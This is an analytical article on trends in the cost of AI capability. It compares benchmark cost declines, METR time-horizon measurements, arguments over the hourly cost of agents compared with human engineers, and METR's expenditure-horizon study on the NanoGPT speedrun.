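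The 900-fold figure comes from the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, which fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens between May and December 2024. The trend line has only four points, and the factor is very large because it converts seven months of rapid decline to a yearly rate. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines had occurred in the most recent year and might not continue. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* later described the result only as a drop of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

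Epoch AI also warned that the price per token might not track the cost of running a benchmark. In a passage quoted by Simian Words, it reported checking this against its own token counts and finding similar declines. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT disagree, and attribute their lower estimates partly to counting the extra tokens that recent models use, especially reasoning models. They also studied a later period and had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. Both findings may be right for their periods, because Epoch AI's data ended when reasoning models were still new.

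*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a 2025 talk, explains that reasoning models complicate the comparison because they often score higher when they reason for longer. The cost of a score therefore depends on both the price of a token and how much reasoning the evaluator pays for.

### The MIT estimates for questions and code

The MIT estimates allow the most direct comparison, because the team used the same sources and regression for GPQA Diamond, the Mock AIME mathematics benchmark and SWE-bench Verified.

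| Benchmark | Annual factor, price-performance frontier | 90% interval | Annual factor, all models | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 | 2.1 to 6.8 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 | 3.7 to 13.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.68 to 32.2 | 1.6 | 0.37 to 6.9 |

On the frontier, the SWE-bench Verified interval contains the intervals for both static benchmarks. The cost of a coding score may have fallen faster than the cost of a score on either static benchmark, more slowly, or not at all.

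Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are equal, so it helps to estimate the ratio between them. The GPQA Diamond factor is 1.1 times the SWE-bench factor (90% interval roughly 0.14 to 9), and the mathematics factor is 2.5 times the SWE-bench factor (roughly 0.3 to 20). These intervals assume that the errors are independent. The errors are probably related, because many of the same models and prices appear in each sample, but the intervals are so wide that a modest correction would not settle whether the rates differ.

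In the sample of all models, SWE-bench Verified has the lowest estimate by a larger margin. This might indicate slower progress for coding agents, but the estimate rests on only 21 data points, which fit the trend poorly.

The two static benchmarks also differ, with a central estimate for mathematics more than twice the one for GPQA Diamond. That gap is larger than the one between GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's 2026 results also show mathematics getting cheaper faster than average. A forecaster who wants to apply a static benchmark's rate to coding agents would therefore have to decide which of the two benchmarks coding agents resemble more.

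### How fast scores rise at a fixed cost

Progress can be measured by how much the cost of a fixed score falls or by how much the score rises at a fixed cost. METR (2026) describes an agent by a curve, *s*(*x*), that gives the score it reaches after spending *x*. The inverse of the curve gives the spending needed to reach a particular score. If the older agent's curve is nearly flat, a small rise in score at a fixed budget corresponds to a very large saving at a fixed score, because the older agent would have had to spend far more to reach the higher score.

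Gundlach and colleagues estimated the rise in score with two regressions:

logit(score) = *α* + *β*1 × *t* + error

logit(score) = *α* + *β*2 × *t* + *γ* × log(price) + error.

Here *t* is the date in years, and price is the cost of running the benchmark. *β*1 measures how fast scores rise when models can become more expensive. *β*2 measures how fast they rise at a constant price, and *γ* is the effect of spending more. If *β*2 is much smaller than *β*1, much of the improvement was associated with higher spending.

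The results for models on the price-performance frontier, with standard errors in brackets, are:

| Benchmark | Points | Yearly rise in logit score | Yearly rise at a fixed price | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 1.30 (0.22) | 0.68 (0.055) | 48% |
| Mock AIME | 42 | 2.60 (0.63) | 2.20 (0.21) | 15% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 1.10 (0.57) | 0.89 (0.33) | 19% |

A model that starts at 50% on GPQA Diamond would reach 79% in a year with a rise of 1.30, or 66% with a rise of 0.68. On SWE-bench Verified, the corresponding scores are 75% and 71%.

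The standard errors are too large to show that higher spending accounts for a different share of progress on GPQA Diamond than on SWE-bench Verified. The point estimates are about half for GPQA Diamond and a fifth for SWE-bench Verified. If the shares were the same, the fixed-price coefficient for SWE-bench Verified would be about 0.57 instead of 0.89. That difference is only one standard error and could easily arise by chance.

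The data give some evidence that coding agents improved at a fixed cost, because the coefficient of 0.89 is 2.7 standard errors above zero. Choosing only frontier models may have contributed to this result. Across all 21 points, the coefficient is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.43, or 1.9 standard errors above zero.

The contrast also reverses in a smaller sample. Gundlach and colleagues ran the same regressions on models that had the best score at their release, whatever they cost. Controlling for price then leaves the GPQA Diamond coefficient at 1.00 but lowers the SWE-bench Verified coefficient from 1.00 to 0.77. This sample has only seven models for GPQA Diamond and five for SWE-bench Verified. Such small samples are unreliable. For example, the regression on the five mathematics models implies that spending more lowers the score.

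The paper also describes frontier progress on SWE-bench Verified as 12% faster than progress adjusted for cost. That figure matches the unadjusted rate for the best-scoring models (1.00) divided by the adjusted rate for the price-performance frontier (0.89). Because the two rates come from different sets of models, the 12% doesn't isolate the effect of spending. Within the price-performance frontier, the unadjusted rate is 24% higher than the adjusted one (1.10/0.89).

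As another check, the team tracked the best score available under several spending limits. On GPQA Diamond, progress leveled off for models under the limits. On SWE-bench Verified and mathematics, scores grew at similar rates under every limit. In mathematics, models that cost $0.10 took about three months to match the scores of $1.00 models. These results agree with the frontier regressions but use the same data, so they add little independent evidence.

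The improvement represented by a 1-point rise in logit score also differs between benchmarks, depending on how much their tasks vary in difficulty. The benchmarks have different baselines too, since random guessing scores about 25% on GPQA Diamond and almost nothing on SWE-bench Verified.

Dividing *β*2 by *γ* avoids this problem because it expresses a year's progress as an equivalent increase in spending. For SWE-bench Verified, this is the factor of about 17 that came from reversing the regression. The same calculation gives 10^(0.68/0.57), or about 16, for GPQA Diamond and about 29 for mathematics. By this measure, progress on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified is almost the same.

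### Why the rates might differ

A coding task costs far more than a question, but that alone doesn't affect how fast the cost falls. If the task costs ten times as much as the question at the start and end of a period, both costs fall by the same factor. Whatever makes the task more expensive changes the rate only if its effect grows or shrinks over time. Most of the available measurements cover only one point in time, so the effects on the rate are still largely conjecture.

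Coding agents read their context repeatedly, and Bai and colleagues found that input tokens make up most of the cost of a run. The cloud company DoiT cites a similar estimate, in which input accounts for about 85% of the cost of a typical 50-turn session with about a million input tokens and 40,000 output tokens. For a static question, most of the cost usually comes from reasoning and the answer.

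The two costs can therefore fall at different rates even when the same provider's price changes apply to both. Suppose the input price falls fourfold and the output price falls twofold. A question whose cost is almost all output becomes about half as expensive. The cost of a coding session that was 85% input falls to 0.85/4 + 0.15/2 = 29% of its original level, a 3.5-fold drop. If the output price fell faster instead, the question's cost would fall more. Better caching would reduce the session's cost much more than the question's. Any estimate of how much these changes have affected the trend at a fixed score is conjecture.

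An agent that finds the faulty code in fewer steps saves the cost of the steps it skips and makes every later call shorter, because it resends its whole conversation at each step. Halving the number of steps cuts the total input tokens to about a quarter, though caching makes the saving in dollars smaller. Costs could therefore fall faster for agents than for static questions, but this is conjecture without step counts for agents that reached the same score in different years.

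A coding agent also has less room to shorten its work than a model answering questions. At Luna's reduced output price of $1.20 per million tokens, the $0.0004 in Roodman and Bye's example buys at most about 330 output tokens. If the example uses that price, Luna must have scored 75% on GPQA Diamond with very little reasoning. A model can sometimes answer a science question from memory, but an agent working on an unfamiliar repository has to read some of the code first. This could eventually make agent costs fall more slowly, though that is also a conjecture, and costs may still be far above their minimum.

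**Failed attempts.** Fan and colleagues measured much higher token use on failures than on successes for some agents, so an agent that gave up sooner could use fewer tokens and get the same score. So could a reasoning model that spends too long on questions it can't answer. Any claim that agents have improved more at this than question-answering models is conjecture.

Measurements on the same models show that the harness can change a coding agent's cost about fourfold. Better harnesses can therefore make agents cheaper to run, but they don't save much on static questions, which need little more than a prompt and a way to read the answer. Harness improvements may have made costs fall faster on coding benchmarks than on static ones, but this remains conjecture.

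Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may explain why higher spending seemed to matter less on mathematics and SWE-bench Verified than on GPQA Diamond. Mathematics and coding are easy to practise because software can check the results, and this training can improve a model without directly raising the cost of running it. The team didn't test this explanation.

Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning and more tool calls, so the gains may come with higher running costs. The same model might need fewer tokens for an easy bug but keep working productively on a hard one, where an older model would have stopped. To separate these two effects, a developer would have to run versions of a model from before and after this training on the same tasks, with the same token limits.

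Distillation might transfer a large model's answers to science questions to a small model more easily than its ability to find and fix bugs over many steps. The cost of answering questions would then fall faster than the cost of fixing bugs. Developers do use distillation, but whether it affects the two kinds of benchmark differently is conjecture. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 is some evidence against the idea, since it scores 88.8% on SWE-bench Verified for about a cent per task, though it may do worse on unfamiliar code.

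These causes push the rate in different directions, so knowing them isn't enough to tell whether coding agents are getting cheaper faster than question answering. A better test would run the same older and newer models on both kinds of benchmark, in one harness, and record every type of token. The counts would show whether token use had fallen more on coding tasks than on question answering. Using one price list for all the runs would keep price changes out of the comparison.

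### Indices that combine questions and agents

Some composite indices record the cost of agentic tasks and static questions together. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (Benjamin Dichter, CatalystNeuro, August 2026) uses data from Artificial Analysis to track the cost of reaching a fixed score on the company's Intelligence Index. For one score, the cost fell from $1.22 per task in February to $0.022 in August, a 56-fold drop in less than six months.

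If that rate continued for a year, the cost would fall more than 3,000-fold. Dichter forecasts a much smaller fall of about 100-fold a year, and the post's summary gives a fall of about 30-fold over the previous year. The 56-fold drop probably includes the steep early decline that Roodman and Bye found for new scores. OpenAI also cut Luna's price by 80% while the cost was falling, which may have contributed.

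The version of the index that Dichter used combines nine evaluations. Agentic tasks have 34% of the weight, coding 24%, scientific reasoning 24% and general capability 18%. Some of the agentic tasks don't involve software, so the index is at best a rough guide to the cost of coding agents. Two models can also reach the same overall score with different strengths, and the cheaper one may be worse at coding.

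Agentic tasks may affect the average cost, and therefore its trend, much more than they affect the score. Suppose an agentic task costs $1.00 on average, every other task costs $0.05, and the average cost uses the same weights as the score. The average is 0.34 × $1.00 + 0.66 × $0.05 = $0.373, and agentic tasks account for 91% of it. Halving their cost would cut the average by 46%, while halving the cost of all other tasks would cut it by only 4%.

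The Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis avoids this mixture because all of its tasks are for coding agents. The company also publishes the cost, token use and running time, so the index could supply the coding records that static price studies lack. But the index has changed too often to calculate a yearly rate so far. Version 2.1 dates only from November, so the company would have to leave the tasks and scoring unchanged until late 2027 to produce a full year of comparable results.

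## Measuring progress when the tasks change

Evaluators repair and replace coding benchmarks so often that few task sets last long enough to show a trend over several years. Researchers can still compare models that ran on different tasks if they can link the tasks. METR puts tasks on a common scale based on how long people take to complete them. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks through models tested on several of the same benchmarks. Both methods measure only ability, so an efficiency trend also requires cost data.

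### Human working time as a common scale

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks. One of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, is to pick the shell script from four file names. One of the longest, which takes about eight hours, is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies.

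METR paid software engineers and other specialists to attempt most of the tasks, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Each model then made about eight attempts per task. The team counted every attempt as a success or a failure and fitted a curve for each model:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's horizon (the task length at which its probability of success is one half), and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 60 minutes and *β* is 0.86, the model solves 64% of 30-minute tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks. It solves 80% of 12-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons for real models.

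The common scale lets us compare GPT-2 (2019) with o3 (2025), even though hardly any task would be useful for measuring both. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, and o3's was 110 minutes. Over this period, the horizon of the leading models doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days).

METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. Agents usually finish much faster than people do, so the horizon does not show how long an agent can work alone.

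### How much the scale depends on its tasks

Changing the tasks still changes the measured trend. When METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. This raised the implied growth in horizons from tenfold a year to 17-fold.

Measured progress depends just as much on the estimates of how long tasks take humans. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they found that models' time horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Those rates imply yearly growth of 37-fold and sixfold, respectively. The researchers suspect the difference comes from SWE-bench Verified's time estimates, which are for an engineer who already knows the codebase and are too low for the easiest tasks. On a few of METR's own pull requests, contractors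 took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

The same proportional increase in time horizon may not always mean the same increase in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for AI barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

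The growth rate seems more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also change if METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, but this bias remains untested for lack of data.

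METR's task set also saturated. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the set had so few very long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* had already noted that only 14 tasks were of the lengths that mattered for the leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably. When METR (2026) corrected a single modelling mistake, recent horizons dropped by up to 20%, while older ones changed less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this set.

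METR has since moved to harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include more open-ended ones and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Timing people on such tasks is expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human times from how well models do, which would avoid a new timing study for every benchmark. But researchers would still have to time some people to notice if the predictions were wrong for a new kind of task.

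### What an hour of an agent's work costs

METR's published horizons show what a model can do with a generous budget. METR picks a harness that suits each model and lets the agent work up to a limit on tokens and time. When the philosopher Toby Ord asked about costs, METR explained that it sometimes spends just enough to reach a model's best performance and sometimes many times that amount, so its total spending is a poor guide to the cost of reaching that performance.

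In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord uses a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that plots each agent's horizon against the spending allowed per task. METR ran each model once with a large budget, then calculated the horizon at each lower budget by counting runs still unfinished at that point as failures. Ord divides the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost, counting the hours a person would need. An agent that needs $20 per task to reach a two-hour horizon costs $10 an hour.

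Ord marks two points on each curve. The "sweet spot" is where the hourly cost is lowest. The horizon grows faster than the spending up to that point, and more slowly after it. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the slope there is 1. The saturation point is where the slope has dropped to a tenth, so that spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord says the choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

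| Worker | Point on the curve | Cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | Lowest | $120 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute horizon | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour horizon | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |

For GPT-5, these figures imply a budget of about $10 per task for the 45-minute horizon and $240 for the two-hour one, an increase of about 25-fold for a horizon less than three times as long.

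Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Ord considers this moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best agents is rising exponentially, and that part of METR's trend comes from spending that can't keep growing. He cautions that the chart covers few models and that he did not plot the costs against release dates. METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of the older o1. Ord found those costs puzzlingly high and suspected the true ones were several times lower.

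### Spending limits and typical costs

A reply published in 2026 argues that Ord's division combines figures for two different tasks. The budget on METR's chart is the most that an agent may spend on any task, and it has to be high enough for the longest tasks, which are longer than the horizon.

For example, a hypothetical agent might typically spend $2 on a two-hour task and $16 on an eight-hour task, and have a horizon of two hours when its spending is unlimited. That estimate is based partly on successes on eight-hour tasks. If METR limited spending to $2 per task, those successes would become failures, and the horizon estimated from the fitted curve would fall below two hours. The limit would have to be $16 to restore the two-hour estimate. Ord's method would then divide $16 by two hours to get $8 an hour, even though the agent typically spends $1 an hour on two-hour tasks.

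In METR's data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but reaching a time horizon in that range took a budget of over $10. Across the models in the reply, a version of Ord's method gave costs of $5 to $59 an hour, or 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful runs near the horizon. Even by Ord's method, every agent in this newer data costs less than his figure of $120 an hour for a human engineer.

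The reply's own measure is the cost of a successful run divided by the cost of a person doing the same task. Each model's figure is the median over successful runs on tasks near its 50% horizon. Current leading models cost roughly 3% as much as a person, and the ratio showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

This objection to Ord's calculation is sound, because he defines hourly cost as the cost of a task at the horizon, which is not the same as a spending limit. His curves still show that the last gains in a model's horizon need a much higher limit than the earlier ones. But the 3% figure has its own problems.

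This figure leaves out failed runs. At the 50% horizon, there is on average one failure for each success. If a failed run costs as much as a successful one, the cost per solved task is 6% of a person's. If a failed run costs five times as much, close to the worst case that Fan and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified, the cost is 18%. In the reply, including failed runs raised the median for o1-preview, o1 and o3, and hardly changed it for most other models. The median is also barely affected by the occasional very expensive run.

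Agents may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for them. The 3% figure would then understate the typical cost, but this should distort the trend less, because every model fails about half the tasks at its own horizon, so a similar share is left out for each. The ratios also stayed well below 1 at the 80% horizon, where fewer failed tasks are left out, although o1-preview and o1 were notably more expensive there.

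The prices are also rough. METR's data give only the total tokens per run, so the author multiplied them by the simple average of the input and output prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. This ignores cache discounts and the small share of output in an agent's tokens. The invented run of 40 calls, which cost $1.19 with caching, would cost $17.82 by this method. The author found the method reasonable for a few tasks with an exact recorded cost, so the error in METR's data may be much smaller. If the error grows with the length of a run, it exaggerates the costs of newer models and may hide a fall in cost. OpenRouter's price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was twice Anthropic's own, which makes an older model look too expensive and could hide a rise in cost.

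METR also used different harnesses for different models. The author thinks harnesses would have to change costs manyfold to affect the trend noticeably, but fourfold cost differences between harnesses have been found on coding benchmarks. If better harnesses cut costs fourfold, they could hide a fourfold rise in what the models would cost to run with the same harness. Users would still benefit from the saving, so harness differences matter more for explaining the trend than for predicting what users will pay.

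Finally, the cost comparison depends on whom the agent is compared with. METR's times come mostly from people new to the task. If a maintainer earns the same wage but needs only a fifth to an eighteenth of the time, an agent that costs 6% as much as a newcomer costs 30% to 108% as much as the maintainer, excluding the cost of reviewing its work.

The reply gives good reason to doubt that agents cost nearly as much as people on tasks at their time horizons. Its data don't support Ord's claim that the hourly cost is rising, but they are too rough to show that it is falling.

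Epoch AI also makes an objection that would hold even if Ord's figures were right. All of his models were among the best available when they came out, so his comparison doesn't show how cheap the same abilities became later. In Epoch AI's example, the first AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model does it for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same task costs $500 two years later. At Epoch AI's rough range of 5- to 10-fold a year, o3's cost of $350 an hour would fall to the human rate of $120 in six to eight months.

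Ord also expects costs to fall after a model's release. He worries about the delay between when an agent can do a task and when using one is worth the price. That delay could lengthen if each new record costs more than the last.

### Ability at a fixed cost and cost at a fixed ability

The reply also measured how fast horizons grow when spending is limited to a fraction of what a person would cost. It calls the result the affordable time horizon. This is the longest task for which

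*P*(success) × *P*(cost within the limit, given success) ≥ 50%.

Suppose a person costs $120 an hour and an agent may spend at most 1/32 of what the person would cost. The limit is then $3.75 for a one-hour task and $7.50 for a two-hour task. If the agent solves 60% of one-hour tasks and 90% of those successes stay within the limit, it solves 54% within the limit, which is above the 50% threshold. If it solves 52% of two-hour tasks and 95% of those successes stay within the limit, it solves 49.4% within the limit, so the agent's affordable horizon is a little under two hours.

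Since 2024, affordable horizons have doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, or grown 12- to 16-fold a year, whether the limit was a quarter, an eighth or 1/32 of human cost, or there was no limit. At 80% reliability, they doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months.

This is evidence against the idea that higher spending relative to human wages explains most of METR's trend. But the strictest limits exclude the more expensive models, so the trend line is then fitted to fewer models, chosen partly for being cheap. The agents also ran without these limits, so they had no reason to plan around them.

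A horizon under a cost limit measures ability at a fixed cost, here a fixed price per hour of human work. To measure the cost of a fixed ability from the same kind of data, a researcher would:

- choose a task length, such as 45 to 90 minutes, and a success rate, such as 50%
- find the lowest spending limit at which each model reaches that rate on those tasks
- calculate the average spending per attempt under that limit, including failures
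- follow the cheapest model over time and fit a yearly rate.

Using average spending avoids the problem in Ord's figures, which used the limit in place of the cost. The resulting annual reduction factor would still combine the effects of algorithms, hardware and markups.

Converting the growth of affordable horizons into this factor depends on the slope of the curve. At Ord's sweet spot, where the slope is 1, doubling the horizon takes twice the spending, so a newer agent with twice the horizon at the same cost has saved about half the money. If the slope stayed at a tenth, as at the saturation point, the older agent would need 2^10, or 1,024, times the spending to double its horizon, and the same improvement could count as a thousandfold saving instead of a twofold one.

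### Training efficiency from time horizons

Time horizons have also produced an estimate of efficiency in training. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In logarithms,

growth of horizon = *e* × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency),

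where *e* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens for each 1% of extra compute. If a researcher knows *e*, the growth of horizons and the growth of compute, the algorithmic part is what remains.

To estimate *e*, the team needed models that differ in compute but share the same algorithms. They used two open-weight families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each available in several sizes. They estimated *e* at about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which is inefficient for some sizes, so the team adjusted the compute figures.

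Algorithms became an estimated 3.5 times as efficient each year, close to the 2.8 times that Ho and colleagues found for pre-training. The 95% interval is 1.9 to 37 times per year (0.667 to 3.614 in natural logarithms).

As a rough example, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. If *e* is 0.454, that growth requires effective compute to increase by a factor of 3.3^(1/0.454), or about 14, each year. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, algorithmic progress accounts for the remaining factor of about 3.

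The estimate depends heavily on a slope taken from two model families. The team measured horizons directly only for Llama, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the rest from scores on other benchmarks. After the adjustment, a single slope fits the 30 data points well, explaining 95% of the variation within the groups, but it shows signs of flattening at high compute. In the newer METR data, horizons double every 89 days. Using that rate in the rough calculation, with everything else unchanged, gives an algorithmic improvement of more than 100-fold a year. The slope from these families may not apply to later models, which learn to use tools and reason at length.

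The estimate has an advantage over Ho and colleagues' because it includes gains from post-training, but it has no term for inference. METR allows generous spending on each task when it measures horizons, so if newer models do better because they reason for longer, the estimate counts the improvement as more efficient training. The factor of 3.5 therefore doesn't measure how fast the cost of running a coding agent falls.

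Whitfill and colleagues also question whether algorithms and compute can be treated as separate causes. In their model, developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of horizons. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows towards 2030, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The model assumes that experiments are limited by compute, not by researchers, so it rules out AI researchers speeding up the work on their own.

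### Linking benchmarks through shared models

Benchmarks can be put on one scale without human timing data if enough models have been run on more than one of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks this way. Nguyen and Fithian explain that it relies on item-response theory, which Zhu also used to put models on one capability scale.

In a simple invented case, model A took only an old benchmark, model C took only a new one, and model B took both:

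| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Not tested |
| B | 80% | 20% |
| C | Not tested | 50% |

The method converts the scores to logits. On the old benchmark, B is 1.39 − (−0.41) = 1.79 above A. On the new one, C is 0 − (−1.39) = 1.39 above B. C is therefore 3.18 above A, although A and C have no benchmark in common. The method predicts 94% for C on the old benchmark and 4% for A on the new one.

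This calculation assumes that both benchmarks measure the same ability and separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. A real index can estimate how sharply each benchmark separates models, but it still gives each model a single score. For a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at fixing bugs, that score would change with a different choice of benchmarks.

The link is also only as reliable as the shared models' scores. Suppose B had seen some of the old tasks in training and would otherwise have scored 70%. Without the contamination, B's lead over A would shrink to 1.25 and C's lead over A to 2.64. B's contamination would therefore have raised the measured progress from A to C by a fifth, even though neither A nor C was contaminated. Such errors are likely to go in the same direction, since newer models have had more chances to train on older benchmarks. Changing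 the harness between B's two tests would distort the link similarly.

The resulting scale has no natural unit. Nguyen and Fithian note that Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie the scale to anything outside them, but that this makes the index harder to interpret. Ten index points, unlike an hour of work, mean something only in comparison with other models.

The index can help show whether progress has sped up. A METR report, summarized by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, used it to assess Anthropic and estimated that capabilities had advanced at roughly twice the earlier rate since October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. Such a comparison relies on the statistical model's assumption that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as one lower down. It also does not account for what the newer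 models cost to run.

To get a cost trend, a researcher could choose a fixed index level and find the cheapest model at that level on each date. But the index puts only scores, not costs, from different benchmarks on a common scale. If model B costs $0.50 per task on the old benchmark and $2.00 on the new one, dividing model C's cost on the new benchmark by four would give a rough estimate of its cost on the old one. The ratio might be two or eight for another model or harness, so the evaluator would need recorded costs for several models run on both benchmarks. The index also covers far more than coding, so the trend would describe general ability unless the researcher built a similar scale from coding benchmarks alone.

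### The budget at which people become better value

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that includes cost, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent improves something as much as a person would with the same money. The agent is better value than the person below that budget and worse value above it. The measure suits open-ended work, such as making a program faster, where a pass-or-fail score would lose most of the information.

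The measure needs two curves to cross, one showing the improvement agents achieve at each level of spending and the other showing the same for people. They cross because agents make quick gains but stop finding improvements sooner than people do. If agents no longer stop sooner, the curves won't cross and the measure will be undefined.

METR estimated how much work each speedup took in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two of the most active contributors estimated spending about 140 hours on six improvements, which together saved 9.8%. From this and other estimates, METR settled on 16 hours of work per 1% of speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The figure excludes most of the time people spent thinking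 about ideas or reading research, so the true cost may be higher.

Six models then tried to improve record number 78, which had a training time of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of chips for experiments. METR reran their solutions many times, because training times vary and a lucky run can look like progress. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no improvement, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speedup, about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60% and 50% of those gains, respectively, and described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs".

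These horizons are sensitive to the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes Claude Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and the ranking of the two models reverses at the lowest cost. The highest figure also exceeds the $10,000 that METR allowed for a run. Much of the spending may be avoidable, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs and METR considers its harness inefficient. METR doesn't expect a cheaper harness to change the horizons dramatically, because the agents' gains level off.

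The agents' curves are more useful for measuring a cost trend than the point where they cross the human curve. A researcher could track how much each new model spends to achieve a 1% speedup without knowing what human work costs. Two agents could have the same expenditure horizon even if one reached its first 1% for half the money.

The contest task also changes as contributors improve the program. Record 78 already included some changes made by AI, and METR expects agents to find fewer improvements in code that other agents have optimized. Starting every model from the same old record would keep the task fixed, but newer models may have seen later solutions in their training data. METR found that this had already contaminated the results of runs from record 12.
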